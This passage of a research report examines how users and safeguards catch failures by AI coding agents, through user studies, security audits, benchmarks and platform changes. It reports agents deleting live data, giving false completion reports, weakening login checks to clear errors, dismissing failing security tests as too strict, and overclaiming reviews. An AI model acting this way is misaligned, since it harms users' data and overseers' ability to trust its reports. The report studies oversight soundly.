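A controlled experiment gives a better measure of what people catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had an obvious defect, which made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect that passed the checks. The researchers told participants beforehand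 that the checks covered only basic functionality.

One task was to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Someone who entered a $50 charge and a $50 refund would have seen a balance of $50 rather than zero. Anyone who thought to try a refund could have run this test without reading code.

The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The table shows how far they got with each one.

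| Furthest point reached | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognizing it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants did only the required checks in just six of the 43 failures. Far more often, they made an extra check that was unlikely to expose the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%), they still rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

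A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with an obvious defect. When a task without a defect came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in that second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, people may become less alert to defects when an agent usually works well.

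The tasks were short and contained planted defects, and the success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the refund task. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Still, it shows that people who can read code often miss defects even when the code is in front of them.

### How much of the gap is skill

Participants who rated their Python skill higher fixed more of the silent defects in this experiment. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The experiment didn't include non-programmers, but they too may get no better at finding such defects by using agents for longer.

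Even the advanced programmers missed 43% of the defects, and people miss some defects because of how they choose to work. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks. They then saw how their solutions had performed, and fixed 51% in the second round. Their knowledge of Python can't have improved much in between. They made extra checks about as often in both rounds (92% and 91% of cases), but the later checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. One participant suspected a trap after seeing the first results and became more thorough. Familiarity with the tasks may also explain part of the improvement.

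Participants gave different reasons for not checking more closely. One decided closer checks weren't worth the effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. Another partly lacked the skill, understanding what the code should produce but not all of how it worked, and accepted it after running the tests. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one regular AI user admitted to knowingly skipping checks and called it "more of a discipline problem".

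Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Careful people may find more defects, but fixing a defect also takes time, so the difference is hard to interpret.

Virk and Liu conclude from their surveys that people had trouble applying what they knew in an unfamiliar technical setting. Choosing not to check can't fully explain the participants' failure to catch errors, because they were warned, told to look for mistakes and offered a chance of extra money. Some participants also seemed uninterested in the AI's method and wanted charts and results they could act on.

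Knowledge of the subject can make up for some of the missing programming skill. For its June report on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic used an AI model to rate how well each user understood the task. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert at the task if they know exactly which rules a script must follow and notice the unusual case it gets wrong.

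In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached what Anthropic calls verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. This small gap is better evidence of how often people finish work than of how often they check it. Anthropic inferred success from signs in the transcript, such as passing tests or a satisfied comment from the user, and both could be present even if the app had a silent failure.

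When sessions ran into trouble, users rated as novices at the task abandoned 19% of them without any code to show for them, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. This resembles the survey finding that non-developers more often give up when they can't understand the code, although a novice at a task may be an experienced programmer.

None of these experiments gave the same task to programmers and non-programmers, so we can't measure how much of the gap comes from skill and how much from choice. The evidence suggests that both groups would find more problems if they put in more effort, although effort alone won't help a non-programmer find a problem that exists only in the code.

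### Noticing misbehavior itself

Virk and Liu's participants compared an analysis with a question, and the Python users compared code with a list of requirements. Neither group had to discover that the agent had deleted something unrelated. Virk and Liu also made sure the explanations were accurate, whereas a misbehaving agent may give a false one. Non-programmers could therefore do worse at catching misrepresentations than these results suggest. They could do better at catching destructive actions, because an empty client list is much easier to notice than a poorly chosen price.

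The closest thing to a direct test is a coding study for which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had answered 50 or more prompts.

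Anthropic had an interest in this result, which it used to argue for replacing most prompts with an automatic check. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, and people may be more careful with their own files. Even so, the rate is very low for commands that were supposed to be obvious.

Anthropic does not break the result down by programming skill. Non-programmers might do worse, or they might refuse more often because they don't understand what they are being asked to approve. However, someone who refused every unfamiliar command would get little done.

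Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked users directly about misbehavior but relied on their opinions. They used Reddit posts to identify 23 kinds of failure, such as reporting actions the agent never took or getting around a security control. In July and August 2026, 73 experienced users of AI agents each read scenarios for five of the 23 and said, for each kind of failure, whether they had experienced it, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice.

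People tended to expect the kinds of failure they considered more severe to be harder to notice. Across the 23 kinds, the rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. For example, getting around a security control had an estimated average severity of 4.24 out of 5, and people expected it to be hard to catch.

The correlation compares two sets of opinions, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. Some may have considered a failure severe because they thought it would go unnoticed. The ratings also don't represent non-programmers. Of the 73 participants, 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research, and 84% used agents to build software features. One participant's remedy was to review the diff every time instead of trusting the agent's summary, but most non-programmers could not do this.

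The same study shows how little people remember without help. Before reading any scenarios, participants had to describe a time an agent had failed them. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure that fit any of the 23 kinds under study, and their answers covered 14 of those kinds. After reading the scenarios, participants together reported experiencing all 23 kinds. For instance, 13 of 16 people said they had encountered excessive flattery or apology, which nobody had mentioned unprompted.

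How many people recognized a kind of failure from a scenario had almost no correlation with how often people recalled it unaided (−0.06) or how often it appeared in the Reddit posts (0.03). The failures that users bring up themselves are therefore a poor guide to which ones they meet most often.

The prompted answers also leave out failures that nobody noticed. Mittal and colleagues found that people more often reported having experienced the failures they considered easy to notice, with a correlation of 0.46. Only four of 17 people said that an agent had passed a check while missing the point of the task. That kind of failure may be rare, or users may usually miss it.

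No published experiment seems to have tested whether non-programmers notice when an agent they are working with deletes something or gives a false report. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026), the second report on the school-trips app, covers only a single case, but it describes a non-programmer facing false reports over several rounds of work.

After the first round of testing, the teacher and the computer scientist sent the agent a long list of faults and requests. The agent worked for 10 minutes and replied that everything was "fully implemented, verified and successfully compiled". The pair tested the items again and found this was false. Users could still enter a future birth date, the new backup files would not open in Microsoft Access, and several reports lacked the subtotals the agent had described.

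They found these faults by using the app and comparing it with the list. The teacher did about 80% of the team's work, including testing most of the app's behavior, so a non-programmer can catch many misrepresentations this way. It took the two of them more than 56 hours in all, compared with a little over three for the agent.

They also found a problem that was not on the list. Without being asked, the agent had added a rule to the database that deletes every record connected to a deleted one. Deleting one county could therefore also remove its towns, schools, classes, trips and pupils' enrollments, possibly hundreds of records in seven other tables. The problem came up when other database software rejected the rule in the part of the app that Christian Mancas was checking.

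One of the agent's reports mentioned the rule, but only as the technical phrase "ON DELETE CASCADE" in a list of features. The teacher could have read the whole report without learning that one deletion might empty much of the database. A cautious non-programmer might have discovered this by deleting a county from a test copy.

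## Failures found late or by someone else

If the two testers of the school-trips app had missed the rule that deletes every record connected to a deleted county, the teacher might have used the app for years before losing data this way. A silent failure that the user misses stays hidden until an expert, security researcher, attacker, customer or breakdown exposes it, and some failures are never found.

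### Who else might find it

The table uses the example of a hair salon's booking site.

| How the failure comes to light | What this tends to expose | What it tends to leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| An expert looks at the results or the code | Something that conflicts with what the expert knows, such as a wrong tax calculation | Parts nobody shows the expert, and faults outside the expert's field |
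| A security researcher probes the site | Ways for a stranger to read or change the data | Wrong totals, missing backups, and any site too obscure to attract attention |
| An attacker breaks in | Data or access worth money | Faults that bring no profit, and often the break-in itself |
| A customer complains | A lost booking, a wrong charge, or another client's details on the screen | Faults that don't affect that customer, or that save the customer money |
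| Something breaks down | The fault behind the breakdown, such as a missing backup on the day the owner needs it | Faults in everything that still works, and sometimes the original cause |

### The error in Paul Sutter's void finder

Paul Sutter is an astrophysicist who has written code since childhood. In February 2026 he showed collaborators a new version of his program for finding cosmic voids, the nearly empty regions between galaxies. Part of the new code came from long sessions with an AI. *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work* (Tangermann, 2026) retells the story from an essay Sutter published in August. By Sutter's account, the new version ran ten times faster than the old one, could handle surveys a hundred times larger, and worked better on messy data.

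Ten minutes into the talk, a collaborator said that something seemed off. The program was mishandling the edges of the surveys. A survey maps only part of the sky, so its map shows no galaxies beyond the edge, even if some exist there. A void finder has to distinguish this unmapped space from a real void. Sutter called the error subtle, but wrote that "everything downstream of it was also wrong".

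Sutter could presumably have read the code, but the collaborator's knowledge of how such results should look exposed the error, apparently without any need to read it. An astronomer who could not program might have caught the error too, and a programmer from another field might have missed it even after reading the code. Speed and capacity are easy to confirm by running a program, so the improvements Sutter could see gave him little reason to suspect the rest.

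It is unclear from this account when the error entered the program or how long it went unnoticed. The ten minutes measure only how quickly someone with the right knowledge reacted to the finished work. Scientists often show unfinished work to people who know the subject well, but a small-business owner who builds a pricing tool rarely has such people to show it to.

### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook, an online forum where AI agents post and people read, opened on 28 January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, wrote on X, "I didn't write a single line of code for @moltbook." He also mentioned having a vision for its technical architecture, so he may know more about software than many non-programmers.

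Within days, outsiders found that strangers could take over the agents' accounts. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported the flaw on 31 January, and Gizmodo's *It Turns Out Social Media for AI Agents Is a Security Nightmare* credits the hacker Jameson O'Reilly with discovering it. The security company Wiz found the same flaw independently.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the company's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and, within minutes, found a key to its database in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. The database ran on a service called Supabase, where such keys are meant to be public and a protection called Row Level Security is supposed to limit which records each visitor can read or change. Moltbook's database lacked this protection, so anyone with the key could read and change everything.

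The database held login credentials for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of those conversations contained keys to accounts with other companies, including OpenAI. Wiz worked with Moltbook's maintainer on the repairs and published a timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts the maintainer |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports the open database |
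| 23:29 | The first fix protects the records of agents and their owners |
| 1 February, 00:13 | The second fix protects private messages and some other records |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that anyone can still edit posts |
| 00:44 | The third fix blocks editing |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more exposed records, including 29,000 email addresses |
| 01:00 | The last fix protects these records |

The flaw was public for less than four days before Wiz reported it, and the repair took just under three hours. The site would have looked the same to its users after the first fix, at 23:29, as after the last. Someone who could test it only by using it might have stopped after the first fix, with the private messages still open to anyone.

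Moltbook is a poor guide to how long such failures usually go unnoticed, because technology journalists and security researchers were already watching the site. Few small booking sites get that kind of attention. Wiz doesn't say whether anyone else copied the data before the repairs.

### An audit of 200 apps

An earlier public vulnerability record, from 2025, describes weak Row Level Security on sites made with Lovable. This and other cases prompted Deng, Fan and Meng's *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), which measures how common such flaws are.

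The researchers searched GitHub for projects with traces of Claude Code or Lovable. To count as vibe-coded, a project had to begin with an AI-written change, and AI had to account for at least 90% of both its changes and its lines of code. This left 9,041 apps, about 96% of them web apps. The researchers randomly picked 200 of the 984 web apps that were online and open to the public.

Two AI agents, each using two sets of security instructions, audited every app and produced 11,150 reports. The researchers merged duplicates, which left 2,125 possible flaws. Another agent discarded those with no workable route for an attack. Two of the researchers then checked the remaining 1,287 by hand and counted a flaw only if both agreed that an attacker could use it.

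An audit of 200 apps confirmed 1,186 flaws in 182 of them (91%) and rated about two-thirds of the flaws high or critical. In 64% of the apps, people could reach data or functions that should have been off limits. In 54%, an attacker could enter text that the app would treat as code or commands, and 51.5% had faults in how they checked who was logging in. The audit also found poor security logging in 57 apps, which could leave an owner with no record of a break-in.

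To check what their method had missed, Deng and colleagues had two outside security researchers audit 20 of the apps without seeing the earlier reports. The researchers found nothing new. With no misses in 20 apps, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/20, or 15%, by a common rule of thumb. This is reassuring, but human auditors may overlook the same things as the agents.

The results are limited evidence about non-programmers because all the apps were open-source projects, and the share of AI-written code doesn't indicate whether the person behind an app could read code. No matching audit covered apps written by professionals, so the 91% doesn't show how much worse vibe-coded apps are.

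### Defaults, mistakes and removed safeguards

Flaws that look the same to an intruder can have different origins. With an insecure default, the agent leaves out a protection that nobody asked for. With an ordinary mistake, it tries to add the protection but gets it wrong or leaves it unfinished. In other cases, the agent weakens an existing safeguard, often to make an error message go away.

These differences affect what counts as misbehavior. If a salon owner asks for a booking site without mentioning database access rules, an agent that omits them may not have departed from the request, but one that disables a working login check usually has.

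Deng and colleagues inferred the origin of each flaw from the code, its comments and its change history. They sorted the flaws into eight types, which fit these distinctions fairly well.

| Origin | Types of flaw in the study | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure default | An unstated security rule missed (658), a design suited only to a demonstration (174) | 832 | 70.2% |
| Ordinary mistake | Protection added in some places but not others (110), temporary code never finished (50), invented technical details (13) | 173 | 14.6% |
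| Weakened safeguard | A security check relaxed or bypassed to fix a visible error (100) | 100 | 8.4% |
| User's action or instruction | A security step left to the user (72), an unsafe instruction (9) | 81 | 6.8% |

The weakened safeguards are the clearest cases of misbehavior. In one app, the login system produced an error. The fix added a second way to log in, with a password written into the code, but the user saw only that the login worked again.

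Some of the other types also involve misleading code. One app had a function whose name implied that it stored login tokens securely, but its "encryption" was a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. Another app called an encryption function that does not exist, and its error handling hid the failure, so it kept storing secrets without effective encryption. A user who asked whether the data was encrypted could easily have received a wrong answer.

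The study can't count misrepresentations of that kind because it examined the code and its history, not the conversations. If an agent disables a check and then tells the user that the login is secure, the change is visible in the project, but the false statement may appear only in the chat.

An outside scan can detect some flaws whatever their cause, but it usually can't show what the cause was. Moltbook's database would have looked equally open whether the agent had never set up Row Level Security, had set it up incorrectly, or had switched it off to clear an error. Wiz traced the exposure to a single setting and recommended that AI assistants turn the protection on by default. That fits the first explanation, in which the agent left an insecure default in place, but only the history of changes could rule out the other two.

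Scans also miss flaws, because a visitor's browser never receives most of the code that runs on the server. In the audit, 52.7% of the flaws were in server-side code. A scanner has to detect them from how the site responds to requests, and may need two customer accounts to test whether one customer can open the other's records. A scanner built into the platform may find more flaws, since it can have access to the code and settings.

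### Agent, workflow and responsibility

Deng and colleagues attribute the flaws to three causes that reinforce one another. One is the agent, which forgets earlier security decisions, prioritizes working features, and misses unstated requirements. Another is the workflow. Professional teams usually have reviews and release checks to catch unfinished work, but the median project in the collection went from its first change to its last in about eight days.

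The remaining cause is that the agent does most of the work, while the user is still responsible for security without necessarily knowing what that involves. In one case, an agent wrote a feature that saved database backups as files and relied on the user to keep them out of the project's public copy. The user published them, exposing people's names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. A professional would probably have known to exclude the files, but nothing on the screen told this user to do so.

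The evidence is strongest for the agent's role. The researchers took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature. They did this three times under each of eight setups, for a total of 1,680 runs. The flaw came back in 434 runs (25.8%). In 90 of those, the agent recognized the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a code comment instead of a fix, and a user who never reads the code won't see the comment.

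The wording of the request made a large difference. With a short request like one a non-expert might write, the flaw returned in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the app should be ready for production lowered this to 11.0%, but a detailed request with technical instructions raised it to 45.7%. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed the detailed instructions too literally and used less of its own judgment. Technical knowledge may therefore do harm if someone uses it to specify features but doesn't check security.

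The other two causes are plausible, but the argument for them is mostly interpretation. The study didn't compare similar apps with and without professional review, or with different people responsible for security.

### Working code and secure code

Benchmarks can measure how often agents write insecure code, because the researchers know in advance which flaw to look for. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that first appeared in December 2025. It has 186 tasks, each based on a feature that human programmers once wrote insecurely and later repaired. The agent receives a description of the feature and writes the code. One set of tests then checks whether the code works, and another checks whether it is secure.

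*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger test, with 450 tasks built from 150 real flaws. Of the six agents tested, the one running Claude Fable 5 did best, writing code that both worked and was secure in 25.1% of tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol was close behind, and the paper also tested it with one added sentence asking for secure code.

| Test and model | Code works | Code works and is secure | Working code that is insecure |
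|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| The same, with a security reminder | 87.6% | 46.2% | 47% |

The last column is one minus the ratio of the second figure to the first. In the older test, 45% of all tasks ended in code that worked but was insecure, compared with 64% in the newer test without the reminder. The tasks differ, so these figures don't measure a trend, but they illustrate how silent failures could replace visible ones as agents write more code that works.

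Neither benchmark shows how often ordinary apps are insecure, since both consist of tasks where a security flaw is known to be likely. Human programmers originally introduced many of the flaws in these tasks, so the flaws are also evidence of what professionals miss.

Some of the flaws are nearly impossible to notice in normal use. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, an agent wrote a password check that answered faster for certain accounts, which would let an attacker work out which usernames exist by timing the responses. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent wrote 33 checks of its own for a file-import feature, and a user who saw the results would have had good reason to feel reassured. The code passed all 14 of the benchmark's functional tests but failed all four security tests.

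Wu and colleagues also had security experts review 120 failed attempts, 20 for each model. One model's code contained security checks that the program never called. When another model's own tests revealed a security problem, it described the test as too strict and did not fix the problem. These cases are closer to misbehavior than simple oversights are, though the user would see the same working feature. *SecureVibe* (2026) compares secure and insecure attempts and finds that agents mostly write insecure code through oversight, by failing to plan or test for security needs that nobody has stated.

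The security reminder helped least where the right answer depends on the particular business. Agents almost never worked out for themselves which information a response should withhold, and they did little better with the reminder. A salon owner needs no technical skill to tell the agent that clients must never see each other's phone numbers, but does have to think of the rule before someone sees the numbers.

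### How long failures stay hidden

The known delays vary widely. Moltbook's flaw lasted a few days, while the developer with the oversized cloud database learned of the problem from a bill after six months. The delay seems to depend less on how serious a failure is than on whether someone with the right knowledge has a reason to look. Moltbook's exposure was severe and took only minutes to find, but it lasted until researchers became curious about the site.

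We can't estimate the typical delay from these cases, because we can measure a delay only once someone finds the failure. Suppose ten apps go online with the same flaw, researchers find it in two of them within a week, and nobody ever finds it in the other eight. The average recorded delay is then at most a week, even if the flaw stays in the other eight apps for years.

The audit of 200 apps partly avoids this problem, because the researchers chose the apps at random rather than in response to complaints. It shows that exploitable flaws are common in vibe-coded apps that are already online, but not how many of those flaws the owners knew about or how many an attacker had used. A later study could at least calculate each flaw's minimum age from the change history, which dates the code that introduced it.

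Even a perfect security audit would miss many silent failures, such as invented customers, a wrong discount or a booking that disappears when the clocks change, because they don't give an intruder a way in. It would have missed Sutter's error, in which a program misread the edge of a galaxy survey, for the same reason.

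## Safeguards that act in the user's place

Outsiders find a failure only if they have a reason to look. Platforms and AI providers take part in every session, so they can check an agent's work automatically and do some of what a programmer would do for a user who can't program, such as the owner of a hair salon. The last column of the table gives each safeguard's main effect.

| Safeguard | What goes in and what happens | What the user learns | Where it fails | Main effect |
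|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | The agent changes a development database, and the platform keeps it from writing to the live one | Which database is which | Some changes still reach live data at publishing | Prevents harm |
| Checkpoints and rollback | The platform saves copies of the project, and a button restores one | A short description of each copy | The user notices the loss too late, or never learns the cause | Repairs damage |
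| Planning-only mode | The agent discusses a request without changing the project | The proposed plan | Protection ends when building starts | Prevents harm |
| Plain-language prompt | The platform describes an action and waits for an answer | What the agent is about to do | The user approves it anyway | Prevents harm |
| Tests and security scans | A program compares the app with expected results or known flaws | A pass, or a list of problems | No test or rule covers the fault | Reveals misbehavior |
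| Second AI | Another model reads the code, the agent's report or its next action | Comments or a warning | The reviewer misses the problem | Reveals misbehavior, or prevents harm if it can block actions |
| Provider analysis | The company searches the records of many sessions | Often nothing | The failure leaves no sign in the records | Reveals misbehavior to the provider |

### What Replit changed after July 2025

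When Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's data, apps on the platform used the same database for development and for live customers. Lemkin's company, SaaStr, reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes within 72 hours. The table compares these changes with what happened to Lemkin.

| Change | Likely effect in Lemkin's case | What it would have left unsolved |
|---|---|---|
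| Separate databases | The agent could not have deleted the live records | It could still have invented people or deleted records in the development database |
| Fuller checkpoints with one-click restore | A quicker recovery | The deletion and its cause |
| Agent access to Replit's documentation | Probably a correct answer about whether recovery was possible | Other false reports |
| Planning-only mode | Lemkin could have asked questions during the freeze without risking changes | No way to enforce a freeze once building resumed |

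None of these changes would have exposed the fake people in the app. Replit offers to copy the development data into the live database when an owner first publishes, so the fake people could even have ended up there too.

Most of the safeguards that SaaStr listed as still missing would help users see what the agent does. The list includes a record of every AI decision and change, review by experienced developers before publication, and monitoring that flags unusual behavior before it causes damage. Lemkin also wanted a freeze that the agent could not break. He kept using Replit but limited what he could lose. According to SaaStr's *We've Now Shipped 3 Vibe Coded Apps to Production*, the company kept its core content on WordPress, a conventional publishing system, in case "the AI agent goes a bit crazy".

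Separate databases don't completely isolate live data. If the agent adds or removes a column in the development database, publishing makes the same change to the live one. A conventional program works out these changes, according to Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*. Replit flags any that could remove data, lets the owner test them on a copy, and waits for approval.

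The owner still has to understand the question. If the agent renames the salon's "phone" column to "mobile", Replit asks the owner to confirm that this is a rename, and without that confirmation it drops the data in the old column. A programmer would recognize the risk immediately, but a salon owner might not know that the answer affects every client's phone number.

Posts on Replit's user forum show similar confusion. In *Development Database?*, a user found a database full of live customer data labeled as the development database and asked where the production database was. Another, in *Database Sync after deployment*, found data missing and could not tell whether the planning mode could see the live database. A third, in *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, had reminded the agent for months that the development and production databases were separate, but it kept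 treating them as one. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common the problem is. The last one suggests that a safeguard can work as designed while the agent misinforms the user about it.

### Repair without an explanation

Rollback lets an owner recover a deleted client list without knowing which command deleted it, or even whether the agent was responsible. It may therefore reduce both the harm and the number of people with a reason to report it.

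Public complaints could fall entirely because of better repair, even if agents delete just as many databases. In a hypothetical case where agents delete 1,000 databases and one owner in ten complains publicly, there are 100 complaints. If rollback rescues 900 of those owners and only one in a hundred of them complains, the total falls to 19, with 9 complaints from the rescued owners and 10 from the rest.

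A rollback can also hide evidence. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, it returns the conversation with the agent to the earlier point along with the files, so the owner may no longer see the exchange in which the agent admitted the deletion. Rolling forward restores the later state, but once the owner makes new changes, the later checkpoints move to a separate branch of the project's history. An AI also writes the checkpoint descriptions, so they may leave out the same things as the agent's summaries.

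Another recovery tool on Replit lets owners browse the live database as it was at an earlier moment before they restore anything. A salon owner could use it to find the hour when the client records disappeared, but not the command that removed them. By default this history goes back only seven days, so it wouldn't help with records that vanished a month ago.

Some evidence suggests that repair makes people less concerned. Two participants in the survey by Mittal and colleagues described throwing out an agent's unwanted work, and one redid the task by hand. They rated the failures "slightly serious" and "not at all serious", and both expected to delegate again. Across the survey, people who had experienced a kind of failure rated it about 0.6 points less severe on a five-point scale than people who only considered it plausible. However, the participant who redid the task also began to review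 every diff, so repair can lead someone who is able to check an agent's work to check it more closely.

The Lemkin incident became famous even though he recovered his data, but he had posted about the deletion before he knew that a rollback would work. A proper test would compare how often users report deletions with and without easy recovery. No published study seems to have made this comparison, and the platforms hold the records of who rolled back and what happened just before.

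### Whether plain-language prompts help

Approval prompts have two weaknesses that plain language might only partly fix. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of the cases. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect. Even a programmer may not know what a short command will do, because it may run a long script that the prompt doesn't display.

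The most relevant experiment is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks. Every prompt described the action in everyday language, including any data, recipient or amount of money involved.

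One group approved or refused every action. The second group had an AI that allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| Design | Average prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
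| AI chooses what to refer | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User sets rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The AI referred all seven unrequested actions to people for a decision, along with three necessary ones. People then approved nearly half of the unrequested actions.

The rules gave less protection because people seldom used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted. It is unclear why they approved more than the other groups did. The comparison was also not fully random, because Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rules group.

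Of the 34 people who decided every action, 12 approved the permanent deletion of the timesheet. They could read what would happen, so technical language was not their difficulty. However, some participants may have wanted the extra actions, and none of the decisions had real consequences.

A permission prompt can also describe an action accurately but leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice records into a file, then asks permission to send the auditor that file. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user would need to know where the contents came from to recognize the problem.

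Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's original instruction and a log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
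| The same facts, organized around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence statement may have helped more than the log, by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so it includes no effect. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

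The statements in that experiment were always correct. In a separate test, the monitor meant to produce these statements detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a user would get no useful warning about the rest. When the monitor could block actions itself, one agent's rate of completed violations fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

Neither experiment compared technical and plain-language prompts among non-programmers, so the effect of wording alone remains unmeasured. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, proposes that prompts also show whether the user can undo an action. A salon owner could use that warning without knowing anything about the command.

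### Tests, scans and a second AI

An automatic test can approve faulty work if it checks the wrong thing. *Veritas* (2026) audits the official tests in several AI benchmarks by feeding them deliberately corrupted outputs. Tests for 6 of 66 tasks in one benchmark and 3 of 70 in another accepted a defective output. The scoring program for one genetics task measured accuracy only on the genes that belonged in the answer, so an agent could add wrong genes without losing points. The tests an agent writes for a salon's booking site probably receive less scrutiny than benchmark tests, whose designers have a strong reason to get them right.

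Security scans look for known kinds of flaws and don't require the owner to think of possible attacks. Replit scans projects before publication, and in April 2026 it added a Security Agent that it says can do a full review in under an hour (Replit, 2026). The announcement is not evidence of how many flaws the agent finds. An owner can follow the agent's recommendation to repair a flaw but usually can't check that the repair worked.

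Asking the original agent to check its own work is a weak safeguard. In the rebuilding experiment by Deng and colleagues, telling the agent to review its changes only lowered the rate at which flaws returned from 25.7% to 23.8%. Giving it a reusable set of security instructions lowered the rate to 11.9%, but made no difference to one common problem, in which an agent postpones a security task and never returns to it.

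A separate AI reviewer may be more independent, but it also misses many defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 past changes to open-source projects, each of which had introduced a known defect. The best reviewers found about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments useful. An owner could easily mistake such comments for a thorough review.

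Two benchmarks from March 2026 had similar results. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) found that eight models detected 15% to 31% of the issues raised by human reviewers, and the systems in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) identified about 40%. The reviewers in Pereira and colleagues' test ran on models such as GPT-5.2, and newer models may do better. That test also counted only one known defect per change, so other real defects a reviewer found did not raise its detection rate.

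The reviewer's account of its own work may also be false. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap. A message that a second AI has checked everything is therefore weak evidence unless the platform also confirms which files that AI opened.

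AI has done much better at checking an agent's report against the records of its work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). The paper's detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, receives the report and the preceding conversation and tool records. It picks out the claims, compares each with the records, and gives its verdict with the evidence.

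On 419 of the reports, the detector achieved a macro-F1 score of 93.06%. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged reports that really contain a false claim, with recall R, the share of such reports that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for accurate reports. If the detector missed false reports about as often as it wrongly flagged accurate ones, a score of 93% would mean roughly 27 mistakes in 419. When the researchers gave the same model the same records and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it scored about 13 points lower, which would mean nearly 80 mistakes.

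These results are not directly comparable with the review benchmarks because the tasks and models differ, but the contrast makes sense. A code reviewer must think of what might be wrong, whereas a report checker starts with a specific claim, such as "all tests passed", and looks for the record that supports it. The checker won't find a security flaw that the report never mentions, but it could give non-programmers an important safeguard by comparing the agent's report with logs they can't read.

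### What only the provider can see

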